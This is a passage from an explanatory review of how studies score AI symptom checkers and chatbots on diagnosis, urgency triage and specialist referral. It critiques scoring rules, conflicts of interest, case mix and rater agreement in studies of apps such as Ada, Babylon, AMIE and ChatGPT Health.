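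The GPs included the reference diagnosis in their top three in 82.1% of cases on average, and the best and worst GP were 15.9 percentage points apart. The apps ranged from 23.5% for Your.MD to 70.5% for Ada. Every GP beat every app on the top-one score. On the top-three score, Ada was 27.5 points ahead of the next app, and the difference between Ada and several of the GPs was not statistically significant.

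Ada Health funded and ran the study. All but one of the authors had worked for the company, had a contract with it or owned a stake in it. Four of the seven GPs had worked for its telehealth service, Dr Chat. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that, because Ada's staff were involved, the vignettes may be worded in a way that suits symptom checkers. They did not publish the vignettes, partly so that app developers could not see them. Researchers who want them must apply to a board at Ada.

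Ada did substantially better on the cases the team had written than on those from NHS Direct. But the GPs did better on them too, with a top-three score 11.7 points higher, which suggests that those cases were easier. The design may also have favoured the GPs over all the apps, because the physician who led the writing of the vignettes played the patient on the telephone. Knowing the answers, that physician could easily have given hints without meaning to.

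The mix of cases affected Ada's score in a later study too. In *Quality of condition suggestions and urgency advice*, Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues tested the app on 48 vignettes adapted for Australia, and its top-three score was 83%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 11 points, but a buyer who saw only this score or only the earlier one would still get a rather different impression of the app.

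Hammoud and colleagues tested five of the same apps two years later, though one of them, Babylon, rarely gave a diagnosis. They don't describe a blinded panel for matching diagnoses, and their rule accepted related diseases. Their published comparisons imply top-three scores of about 71% for Ada, 40% for Buoy, 39% for K Health and 41% for WebMD, compared with 70.5%, 43%, 36% and 35.5% in Gilbert and colleagues' study. One might expect these differences in method to produce higher scores, but the looser rule may have made little difference, or harder vignettes may have offset its effect. Only scoring the same answers under both rules could show which explanation is right.

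### Cases without an answer

Some apps in Gilbert and colleagues' study gave no diagnosis for many vignettes because they excluded young children or pregnant women, did not recognise the symptom, did not cover mental health, or declined to name a condition when the symptoms were severe. The main analysis counted every missing answer as wrong, which the researchers call the required-answer approach. The provided-answer approach leaves these cases out. Gilbert and colleagues show the provided-answer scores only in a chart, so the values in the last column were calculated by dividing each app's required-answer score by the share of cases it answered.

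| App | Cases answered | M3, all 200 cases | M3, answered cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 71% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 49% |
| K Health | 74.5% | 36.0% | 48% |
| Mediktor | 80.5% | 36.0% | 45% |
| WebMD | 93.0% | 35.5% | 38% |
| **Babylon** | **51.5%** | **32.0%** | **62%** |
| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 45% |
| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 36% |

Babylon moves from sixth place to second. In MedCity News' *Primary care physicians outperform eight symptom-checking apps* (2020), its spokesperson complained about the required-answer approach and said that where Babylon had made a suggestion, it did not differ significantly from the best app. The numbers are consistent with that, because Babylon answered only 103 cases and the gap between 62% and 71% therefore has a margin of error of about 11 points. But the true gap could also be as large as 20 points, so the result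 is weak evidence that the two apps were equally good.

The required-answer score is more useful to someone choosing an app for a whole family, since an app that excludes children can't assess a feverish child. For an adult with a common complaint, the provided-answer score is more relevant, but it can mislead when an app avoids difficult cases, because answering only when the diagnosis is obvious raises its score.

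A similar choice inflated an earlier score for Mediktor, according to Gilbert and colleagues. A Spanish emergency department study reported a top-three score of 75.4%, but it counted only patients whose final diagnosis the app could suggest. Gilbert and colleagues put the score at 63.0% for all patients, and the top-one score at 34.0% instead of 42.9%. If the added patients all count as misses, both scores should fall by the same proportion. They fall by 16% and 21%, so at least one of the four figures is probably wrong.

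The fairest comparison uses only the cases that every app answered. Hammoud and colleagues did this for five apps, after excluding Babylon, which had produced a list for only 34 of their 400 vignettes. Avey's top-three score was 2.2 times Buoy's across all 400 vignettes and 1.6 times Buoy's on the shared ones. Avey's relative lead over Ada stayed at 22% because Ada had answered every vignette. Hammoud and colleagues also published scores for "succeeded" cases, which left out only sessions that had crashed or could not start. Sessions that ended without a diagnosis still counted as misses, so this hardly raised Babylon's score. Any paper that reports a score without the unanswered cases should therefore define which cases it removed.

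### Eye specialists and AMIE

Recent systems do much better on the same kind of score. In the October 2025 ophthalmology study, five case authors wrote 100 vignettes about eye disease. The nine ophthalmologists who took part were three residents (doctors in specialist training), three fellows and three consultants, and one from each grade answered each vignette. They gave their top three diagnoses, read the answer from Google's AMIE, and could then revise their own.

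| | M1 before | M3 before | M1 after | M3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 83.0% | 92.0% | – | – |
| Residents | 90.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% | 97.0% |
| Fellows | 78.0% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 94.0% |
| Consultants | 83.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 95.0% |

AMIE's top-three score was two points above the consultants', a difference of two vignettes, and four points below the residents'. Each grade had only three people, so the order of the grades may be due to chance. It may also reflect the choice of cases, because the authors took the conditions from the outline of an American specialist examination and from standard textbooks, which residents are likely to have studied recently. The vignettes also included examination findings and key test results, so they gave much more information than a patient's own account of a sore eye would.

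The study's 95% interval for AMIE's top-one score, 78.7% to 87.0%, is too narrow. It is about as wide as 300 independent answers would produce, so the calculation apparently counted each of AMIE's 100 answers three times, once for every ophthalmologist who had the same case. With 100 answers, the margin is about 7 percentage points instead of 4. This doesn't change the main finding that AMIE and the specialists scored about the same. On the 3-2-1-0 scale, AMIE averaged 2.66 points and the ophthalmologists 2.64.

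After reading AMIE's answer, the ophthalmologists averaged 2.76, an improvement that was statistically significant for fellows and consultants but not for residents. They changed their list of diagnoses in 32.3% of cases. The study had no comparison group that took a second look without AMIE's answer, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the case. Agreement on the top-three result rose from 81% to 91%, but the three physicians had all read the same advice, so their revised answers were no longer independent.

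### All or nothing on the MSD Manual cases

The results of another test seem less encouraging. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case proceeds in stages, from the differential diagnosis through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment, and at each stage the reader must select every option that applies. The models answered in free text, and a medical student compared each answer with the answer key.

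The models often failed on more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. But when they had all the relevant information, all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study.

The scoring rule accounts for much of this gap. To pass, an answer had to include every correct option and leave out every incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each of them correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are unrelated, it will get all ten right in 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, of questions and fail the other 80%. A final diagnosis usually has a single correct option, so a model that recognises the disease has answered the whole question. In the calf case, the AI's list would fail under this rule because it includes muscle strain and leaves out the cyst. A list with only thrombosis and cellulitis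 would also fail, as would a blank answer.

Rao and colleagues also report the average proportion correct, which evidently gives credit for partly correct answers. By this measure, the models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. After adjusting for differences between questions, the researchers estimate that the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, compared with about 70 points lower when only perfect answers count. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest stage, as it had been for an early ChatGPT in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, a 2023 study by some of the same researchers. The models are weak at differential diagnosis, but "fails 80% of the time" exaggerates the weakness.

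The study's new summary score, PrIME-LLM, also makes the models look further apart than they are. It plots accuracy at five kinds of task on the arms of a five-pointed chart and takes the area of the resulting shape as a share of the maximum. If the accuracies, in the order of the arms, are *a*₁ to *a*₅, the score is:

(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

A model with the same accuracy on every task therefore scores the square of that accuracy. Grok 4's 0.78 corresponds to a uniform accuracy of 88%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's 0.64 to 80%. The new score and plain accuracy rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, although Rao and colleagues argue that the new score shows differences that plain accuracy misses. The score also depends on the order of the tasks around the chart. A model with 100% on three tasks and 60% on two would score 0.71 if the two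 weak tasks were adjacent and 0.68 if they weren't.

Rao and colleagues switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and web search, so the results probably understate what the models could do in normal use. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, now have more capable successors. But the cases are freely available online, which could have helped the models if the answers were in their training data.

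The paper contrasts the models with clinicians, who "preserve uncertainty" and refine their list as they learn more, but no clinicians took the test. Physicians would probably also fail many of the differential diagnosis questions. The three physicians in Hammoud and colleagues' study listed an average of 46.6% of the reference conditions, so they cannot have given a complete list in more than 46.6% of cases, even without deductions for wrong entries. Physicians might do better on the MSD Manual's questions, because choosing from printed options is easier than writing a list from memory. It is unknown whether an 80% failure rate is worse than physicians would have on the same questions under the same scoring rule.

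## Scoring urgency advice and specialist referral

Urgency levels have an order, so a score can record how far wrong the advice was and in which direction. The simplest score is exact match, the share of cases where the advice and the reference answer give the same level. The remaining cases divide into undertriage and overtriage.

A study should calculate each of these two error rates from only the cases in which that error was possible. No system can undertriage a patient whose reference answer is self-care, or overtriage one who needs an ambulance. Suppose the reference answer is self-care for 60 of 100 vignettes, and a system gives advice that is not urgent enough for eight of the other 40. Its undertriage rate is 8% of all cases but 20% of the cases it could have undertriaged.

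### From an app's wording to a level

Physicians in a study can choose an urgency level from a printed list, but symptom checkers and chatbots use their own words, so someone has to decide which level "see a doctor soon" belongs to. Even precise advice may fall between levels, as "within 24 to 48 hours" falls between "same day" and "within a week" on the calf case's four-level scale. A sensible rule, fixed before testing begins, is to score the longest delay the advice allows, since some patients will wait that long.

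In their 2020 comparison of eight apps and seven GPs, Gilbert and colleagues had a panel of three physicians rate the urgency of each vignette on a six-level scale that was not taken from any of the apps. They converted the apps' own levels to this scale by a fixed scheme, leaving out WebMD because it marked individual conditions as urgent but gave no overall advice. A fixed scheme stops researchers from favouring an app case by case, but if an app has only three levels and each corresponds to one of the six, it can never exactly match the other three.

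*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Based Chatbots in Analyzing Orthopedic Pathologies* converted each app's urgency wording separately to a five-step scale. It reports that two of the three apps rated urgency "too low" far more often than "too high", yet it concludes that the apps were more cautious than the physicians. Both statements can be true only if lower numbers on the scale mean greater urgency. Many emergency departments number their most urgent level 1, so "one level higher" can mean opposite things in different papers, while "more urgent" and "less urgent" are unambiguous.

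The same study scored urgency only in cases with a correct diagnosis. In those cases, Symptomate's advice was right 51.0% of the time and Babylon's 41.0%. Across all 30 vignettes, Symptomate was right in 13.3% and Babylon in 37.5%. The researchers used Babylon only for urgency advice, so none of its cases were dropped for a wrong diagnosis. Symptomate's 51.0% is based on six to nine cases for each physician who entered them. Urgency scores should include every case, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still needs to reach a doctor in time.

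### Allowing one level too low

Gilbert and colleagues called advice safe if it was at most one level less urgent than the reference level. The GPs gave safe advice in 97.0% of cases on average. Three of the apps, in their versions from late 2019, did about as well: Symptomate (97.8%), Ada (97.0%) and Babylon (95.1%). Your.MD scored 92.6%, Mediktor 87.3%, K Health 81.3% and Buoy 80.0%. These percentages exclude vignettes for which an app gave no urgency advice. K Health's percentage also excludes 12% of the vignettes because one of the physicians entering the cases failed to record the advice.

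Symptomate had the highest safety score of any app but the second-lowest score for top-three diagnoses, 27.5%. An app can give safe advice about a disease it doesn't recognise if it is cautious enough.

Allowing a difference of one level is reasonable because physicians disagree, but the effect depends on the scale. One step may be small on a six-level scale, while on the four-level scale in the calf case, one step below "same day" is an appointment up to a week later.

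Gilbert and colleagues also made a weighted table that, unlike the standard weights for kappa, penalises errors by direction as well as size. Advice gets one penalty point for each level that it is too urgent (overtriage) and two for each level that it is not urgent enough (undertriage). Doubling the penalty for undertriage may be about right for a sore throat but far too lenient for a blood clot.

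### A lowest and a highest acceptable level

Two physicians can reasonably choose different urgency levels for the same patient. In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018) therefore asked a senior physician, acting as judge, to set the lowest and highest acceptable level for each case. Advice counted as safe if it was at or above the lowest level, and as appropriate if it was within the range.

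The study tested a system made by Babylon, which employed most of the authors. GPs played patients from 100 vignettes in mock consultations with seven other GPs, hired for the experiment, and with Babylon's chatbot. The urgency scale had six levels: ambulance, emergency department, GP within six hours, GP within a week, pharmacy and self-care. Three of Babylon's own GPs later set urgency ranges for the same cases, so the answers have four sets of scores.

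| Who set the ranges | AI safe | Doctors safe | AI appropriate | Doctors appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 97.0% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Babylon GP 1 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 74.0% | 83.5% |
| Babylon GP 2 | 81.0% | 75.3% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| Babylon GP 3 | 90.0% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

Advice that is safe but not appropriate must be more urgent than the range allows, so subtracting the appropriateness score from the safety score gives the overtriage rate. By the judge's ranges, the AI overtriaged 7.0% of cases and undertriaged 3.0%, while the doctors overtriaged 2.6% and undertriaged 6.9%. They made errors about equally often, but the doctors' errors, unlike the AI's, were mostly on the dangerous side.

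Razzaki and colleagues conclude that the AI was safer than the doctors with only a minimal loss of appropriateness. The scores under the judge's ranges support this, but under GP 1's ranges the AI was 9.5 points less appropriate than the doctors and overtriaged 16% of cases. The AI had the higher safety score under all four sets of ranges, but its 3.9-point lead under the judge's ranges has a margin of error of about 4 points, even if every consultation is treated as independent. Each doctor also saw only 47 to 78 of the 100 cases, so the doctors and the AI were not assessed on exactly the same cases.

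The ratings depended more on who judged the advice than on whether it came from a doctor or a machine. The judge rated one doctor's advice safe in 89.7% of cases, while GP 2 rated it safe in 60.3%. The judge had also helped to write the vignettes, and may have set some ranges with the intended disease in mind. A judge who accepts wide ranges gives everyone high scores, so studies using this method should report how many urgency levels the average range covers.

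The next table applies the rules to the calf case, where the reference answer is "same day". For the range rule, it assumes the judge accepts both "same day" and "emergency".

| Advice to the woman | Exact match | Gilbert and colleagues' safety rule | Gilbert and colleagues' penalty | Razzaki and colleagues' range rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | No | Safe | 1 | Safe and appropriate |
| Same day | Yes | Safe | 0 | Safe and appropriate |
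| **Within a week (the AI's answer)** | **No** | **Safe** | **2** | **Unsafe** |
| Self-care | No | Unsafe | 4 | Unsafe |

On a scale this coarse, a rule that accepts a week's wait with an untreated clot is too lenient.

### Emergency care for everyone

A system that sends every patient to the emergency department gets a perfect safety score under both rules. The following table shows the results of giving every patient the same advice when the cases are split evenly across the scale's four levels.

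| Advice to every patient | Exact match | Safe if at most one level too low | Safe only if not too low | Overtriage, all cases | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 25% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 1.50 |
| Same day | 25% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 1.25 |
| Within a week | 25% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 1.75 |
| Self-care | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 3.00 |

A system that told everyone to see a doctor the same day would also be rated perfectly safe under Gilbert and colleagues' rule, even though it would never send a patient having a heart attack to hospital immediately. A safety score means little without the overtriage rate. The penalty score counts overtriage, but a single average can't show which kind of error a system makes.

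How much overtriage to accept is a policy choice. Gaber and colleagues note that trauma services aim to keep undertriage at or below 5% and overtriage at or below 35%. A trauma centre can plan for that many false alarms, but the same rate in a free app with millions of users could fill emergency departments with people who have minor illnesses such as colds.

Gaber and colleagues tolerated errors in the opposite direction from Gilbert. Their 2,000 emergency department records included a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and they accepted the recorded level or one level more urgent, but nothing less urgent. Given only symptoms and personal details, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the recorded level exactly in 62.2% of cases and met the looser rule in 82.8%, so it overtriaged 20.6% of patients by one level. A version of the same model that could search medical abstracts had more exact matches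 (64.1%) but scored lower under the looser rule (78.2%) because it overtriaged fewer patients by one level.

Most of the recorded patients were at level 3, and level 2 was the next most common. A system that answered "level 2" for everybody would have passed the looser rule for all of them. Any study that uses a looser rule should report the highest score possible from giving every patient the same answer, which is quick to calculate.

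### ChatGPT Health and the borderline cases

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, its consumer service for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it from January 9 to 11 and published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in *Nature Medicine* on February 23. NDTV (2026) reported their finding that the service had undertriaged more than half of the emergencies.

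The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results or examination findings, making 60 vignettes. They created 16 variants of each vignette by changing the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the prompt included a remark that might sway the answer. Each of the resulting 960 prompts was given in a new conversation. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

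Three of the paper's authors, all physicians, set the reference answers independently. When they thought the evidence supported two neighbouring levels, both counted as correct. Half of the vignettes turned out to be clear cases and half borderline. Fleiss' kappa was 0.90, but one of the three had compiled the guidelines they all consulted, so the figure measures agreement between people who had read the same selection of evidence. The reported interval, 0.88 to 0.92, is about a quarter as wide as 60 vignettes would normally give, possibly because the calculation counted each vignette's 16 variants as separate cases.

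A supplement to the paper, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, gives the guidelines and reasoning for every scenario, which few studies do. One scenario is much like the calf case: a 47-year-old has had a swollen, sore calf for two days after a six-hour flight. The panel accepted both C and D. The cited British guideline calls for an ultrasound result within four hours if possible. If not, doctors should start anti-clotting treatment and get the scan within 24 hours. The correct level depends on where the patient lives, because some places have outpatient clinics that can do this and others have only an emergency department that can.

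Because the reasoning is public, readers can also check it. The supplement gives 24 hours as the limit on acceptable delay, yet level C allows 48. The patient's risk score in the supplement also includes a difference of more than 3 cm between the calves, although the difference in the vignette is about 2 cm. The patient would probably need a prompt scan anyway, since a blood test in one version also suggests a clot. Even with a guideline, physicians still have to match it to the patient and to the scale.

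| Accepted level | Vignettes | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home | 8 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B, weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C, 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D, emergency department | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| A or B | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B or C | 4 | 75.0% | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| C or D | 24 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

ChatGPT Health answered correctly 66% of the time on clear cases and 96% of the time on borderline ones. The borderline score is much less impressive than it looks because level C was acceptable in 28 of the 30 borderline vignettes. A system that always answered C would have scored 93% on those and 33% on the clear cases.

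Accepting a wide range of urgency levels can also hide changes that matter to the patient. In borderline cases, the remark designed to sway the answer raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, and about half of the changes were to less urgent care. A patient whose advice drops from "emergency department now" to "within 24 to 48 hours" may well act differently, but the score stays the same if both levels are acceptable. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, though the confidence intervals were too wide to rule one out.

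Most errors in clear cases were overtriage. When a patient could stay at home and the vignette gave no test results, 95.3% of answers recommended seeing a doctor. The four home-care scenarios include blood in the urine after exercise and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. Some physicians would want to see those patients at least once, so part of this overtriage may reflect disagreement with the panel.

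The 51.6% undertriage rate for emergencies rests on two scenarios. In one, a patient's asthma attack has only partly responded to an inhaler. In the other, a patient with type 1 diabetes is developing ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health undertriaged the asthma case in 28 of 32 answers (88%) and the diabetes case in five of 32 (16%), so the overall rate depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose.

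The diabetes scenario counts as a clear case, although the supplement describes the patient's blood results as at the boundary of the diagnostic criteria. Another supplementary file describes them as meeting the criteria. Either way, most physicians would probably want this patient in hospital that day, because ketoacidosis can become severe within hours.

During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Across these four scenarios and the two original ones, the undertriage rate was 17%. A reviewer objected that the model seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper suggested, and that 960 prompts were not 960 separate tests if the variants hardly changed the output. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the two original scenarios are harder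 because the emergency depends on how the illness is likely to progress. That is plausible and a reason to take the asthma result seriously, but two scenarios are too few to give a general rate for emergencies.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, later gave the same 60 vignettes to OpenEvidence, the question-answering tool for physicians. Caution helps a system on the set's four emergency vignettes but can count against it on the 26 other clear ones, so comparing the two products requires both error rates.

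### A letter or a sentence

Another reviewer complained that real users don't ask for a single-letter answer. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They ran one variant of each of the 60 vignettes on six general-purpose models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which now have successors. A language model rewrote the vignettes as messages from patients, and a physician with emergency experience checked every rewrite against the original. Eight rewrites needed replacing, four because they had softened signs of urgency.

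| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

With the same rewritten message, the undertriage rate in emergencies was 21% when the models chose a letter and 50% when they answered in sentences. All the answers in sentences that were scored as undertriage recommended same-day care. The scale has no same-day level, so the scorers put these answers under C, with advice to see a doctor within two days. An asthma patient who needs an emergency department may still be worse off with a same-day appointment, but much of the apparent difference between the two formats comes from the missing level. The scale should have included "same day", especially because the British guideline for a suspected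 clot sets time limits in hours.

Models sometimes give better urgency advice in free text than when they choose a letter. In a separate experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked each of five models for 25 answers in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care and GPT-5.2 chose it four times, but both recommended emergency care in every free-text answer. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Studies should therefore test the kind of answer that users will receive.

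Free text also brings back the problem of mapping answers to urgency levels. In 60% of their free-text answers, the models made more urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report, such as a new symptom. Two language models assigned these answers to levels, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditional advice. They disagreed on 11.5% of answers. A physician who did not know their choices then labelled a deliberately difficult sample of 24 answers and often disagreed with the two models.

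The researchers re-examined 15 of the disputed answers and found that the physician had been answering two questions at once. The physician agreed with at least one of the language models in all 15 cases when asked only what the model had recommended, but chose a level inside the reference range in only six when asked what the patient needed. Raters should answer these questions separately, because the first tests whether the scoring is accurate and the second tests whether the reference answer is correct.

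### Whether to refer, and to whom

A referral also involves two decisions: whether the patient needs a specialist at all and, if so, which one. Many studies score only the choice of specialty. Suppose 30 of 100 patients need a specialist, and a system refers all 100 and names a suitable specialty for 27 of the 30. Three figures describe its performance:

- It referred 100% of the patients who needed a specialist.
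- Only 30% of its referrals were necessary.
- It chose a suitable specialty in 90% of the necessary referrals.

If a paper reports only the last figure, readers can't see the 70 needless appointments. These have the same effect as sending everyone to the emergency department, except that they lengthen specialists' waiting lists.

More than one specialty is often a right answer. The reference answer for the calf case is acute medicine, but an emergency physician, a vascular specialist or a GP with access to a scanner could also arrange the woman's care. Acute medicine is a recognised specialty in Britain, while many American hospitals would direct her to the emergency department. In Germany, as Gaber and colleagues point out, patients can see a specialist without seeing a GP first, so an app there may need to name a specialist for problems that a GP would handle elsewhere.

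A reference panel should therefore name the health system it has in mind, decide first whether a GP could manage the problem, and then list every specialty it would accept. It also needs a rule for overlapping names, such as "orthopaedics" and "orthopaedic surgery". As with urgency, a useful baseline is to give every patient the same answer. A system that suggests internal medicine, emergency medicine and general surgery for every hospital patient may score surprisingly well if only one of the three has to be correct.

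### Specialties taken from the final diagnosis

Gaber and colleagues compared the three specialties each model suggested for a patient with a reference list that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had derived from the patient's final diagnoses. They didn't assess whether the patient needed a specialist at all, because the records didn't include that information. They counted a patient as a success if any suggestion was on the reference list, and also calculated a second score by dividing the number of correct suggestions by the length of the shorter of the two lists.

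One example patient had alcohol withdrawal, pancreatitis, a low platelet count, schizoaffective disorder and HIV. The reference list was addiction medicine, gastroenterology, haematology, psychiatry and infectious disease. The model suggested gastroenterology, hepatology and addiction medicine. Two of the three were on the list, so the patient scored 1 by the first method and 0.67 by the second. Across all patients, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.05% by the first method and 78.26% by the second.

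Neither method accounts for which specialist the patient should see first. Dividing by the length of the shorter list also reduces the penalty for wrong suggestions. If the reference list contains only cardiology, a model that suggests cardiology and two irrelevant specialties gets full marks.

Another weakness of the reference answers is that they depend on diagnoses made after tests. A person at home with stomach pain needs to know where to go first, which may not be to the specialist who eventually treats the disease.

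The four clinicians who checked the reference specialties worked in two pairs on a subset of 400 cases. Each clinician reviewed 200 cases, the same ones as their partner. They rated the model's choice as correct, partly correct, reasonable but not the best, or incorrect. The share they rated correct ranged from 68.9% to 93.8%. One clinician rejected no specialties and another rejected 9.15%. Both had reviewed the same 200 cases, so the difference reflects their standards rather than the difficulty of the cases.

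The clinicians' affiliations match those of four of the paper's authors, who worked in radiation oncology, radiology and gynaecological oncology. None of those departments normally decides where a new patient should go. The clinicians also saw the model's choice before judging it, which makes it easier to accept than if they had first named a specialty themselves. A low rejection rate shows that the specialties were defensible, but not that physicians would have chosen them.

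### August's 95.8%

In December 2024, Bhatt, Ayyagari and Mishra reported in *A Scalable Approach to Benchmarking the In-Conversation Differential Diagnostic Accuracy* that a chatbot called August had referred patients to the right specialist in 383 of 400 cases (95.8%). All three worked for the company that makes August. They took the 400 vignettes from Hammoud and colleagues and had a language model play each patient. They counted a referral as correct if the user would have reached the right specialist by following August's output.

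The paper says that qualified doctors judged that output, but it doesn't give their number or specialties. It also doesn't say whether they worked for the company, how often they disagreed, or who decided which specialist was the right referral. The results come in 14 groups, such as cardiovascular and urology, and the group may have served as the reference answer.

| Group | Cases | Correct first diagnosis | Correct referral |
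|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmology | 18 | 77.8% | 100% |
| Infectious diseases | 29 | 69.0% | 96.6% |
| Nephrology (kidney disease) | 16 | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Haematology (blood disorders) | 23 | 69.6% | 73.9% |
| All 14 groups | 400 | 81.8% | 95.8% |

August named the right disease first in 327 cases, so in at least 56 others it found the right specialist without the right first diagnosis. Choosing a specialist is easy when the symptoms point to one part of the body. An ophthalmologist is the right referral for almost anyone with a painful eye, whichever eye disease they have. Blood disorders are harder because they often begin with tiredness or bruising, which could lead to several departments. The 95.8% figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases and would probably be lower in a set with vaguer symptoms.

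All 400 cases count towards the referral score, including common illnesses that a GP could treat. In the paper's sample conversation, a tennis player has had a sore shoulder for a week. August recommends rest, ice and painkillers first, then a healthcare professional if the pain persists. That is sensible advice, but it isn't a referral to an orthopaedic specialist, and the scoring method has no category for patients who don't need a referral yet. Bhatt and colleagues could have avoided much of this problem by asking a few independent GPs, before the test, whether they would refer the patient in each vignette and to which specialties.

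## Panels that grade the AI's answers

Checking an answer against a reference can show whether the AI named the right disease, but not whether a physician would accept the rest of the answer, such as irrelevant diseases that a top-three score ignores. Some studies therefore ask a panel to grade the whole answer. Razzaki and colleagues did this for Babylon's system because they thought a useful list should include the relevant diseases and leave out irrelevant ones. The journal version of their study, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), concludes that there is probably no adequate gold standard for a list of diagnoses.

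The drawback is that a grade depends on the judge's own view of the case, which may be wrong. *Benchmark evaluation of multi-modal large language models for ophthalmic diagnosis* describes a compromise in which two ophthalmologists graded, on a five-point scale, how closely each model's free-text answer agreed with the diagnosis published with the case. Because they were given the diagnosis, they only had to judge how much credit to give an answer that was close but not exact.

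### Wording the scale

A number on a scale means little without a description of what earns it, which researchers call an anchor. Babylon's judges graded a list of conditions "excellent" if they found nothing wrong with it, "good" if it had minor faults such as an imperfect order, "okay" if it was generally acceptable, and "poor" if, for example, it left out the most important conditions or included completely unrelated ones.

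Three newer studies use longer scales. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) describes all five grades. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which 37 physicians graded case analyses by AI models and doctors, describes only grades 1, 3 and 5. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes all six grades of SAFE-Triage, its framework for testing emergency triage tools.

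The table shows how a judge might grade the AI's list for the calf case (muscle strain, deep vein thrombosis, cellulitis) on each scale.

| Scale | Closest description | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Babylon | Minor faults, such as the order of the list | Good (second best of four) |
| Audiology | Plausible first diagnosis, but a notable error of priority or missed clues | 2 out of 5 |
| Case analyses | Inaccurate, but in the right direction | 3 out of 5 |
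| SAFE-Triage | Partly correct, with notable omissions and some risk | 3 out of 6 |

The same answer is second best on one scale and second worst on another, so grades from different studies are not comparable. Judges using the same scale could also disagree. One who thinks mainly about the clot reaching the lungs might give the list a 1 on the third scale, which means a severe misdiagnosis with serious consequences.

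Some anchors also combine two questions. The lowest audiology grade, for example, is for a leading diagnosis that is "unlikely/unsafe". Muscle strain is a fairly likely cause of a sore calf, but treating this woman for a strain would be unsafe. Two judges who agree on both points could still choose different grades, so accuracy and safety need separate items.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* gave its physicians a description and an example of each grade, and defined grades 1 and 2 as clinically meaningful errors. A definition like this gives the grades a practical meaning and sets the pass mark in advance.

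A scale with an odd number of grades has a neutral middle grade, which judges can choose when they don't know. One of Won and colleagues' physicians did this with unfamiliar cases. A six-point scale has no middle grade, so judges have to choose a side.

### Whole answers, single sentences and rankings

A long answer can contain both good and bad advice, which a single grade hides. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians agree more when they grade one sentence at a time. They took 100 questions from real patients, each with answers from a physician and two older language models. Three physicians graded each answer, some as a whole and some by sentence.

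| Agreement between physicians (kappa) | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Does it mention the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

The ranges reflect two ways of combining the sentence grades. Judging sentences separately helped with correctness but not with relevance, which depends on the rest of the answer. It is also a poor way to find omissions, because failing to mention a blood clot doesn't make any single sentence wrong.

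Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible grades. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it stays high when almost everything gets the same grade. Most individual sentences were probably correct, so the kappa of 0.90 may be high partly because the task was easy. Grading six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for grading the answer as a whole, but grading three sentences gave similar results.

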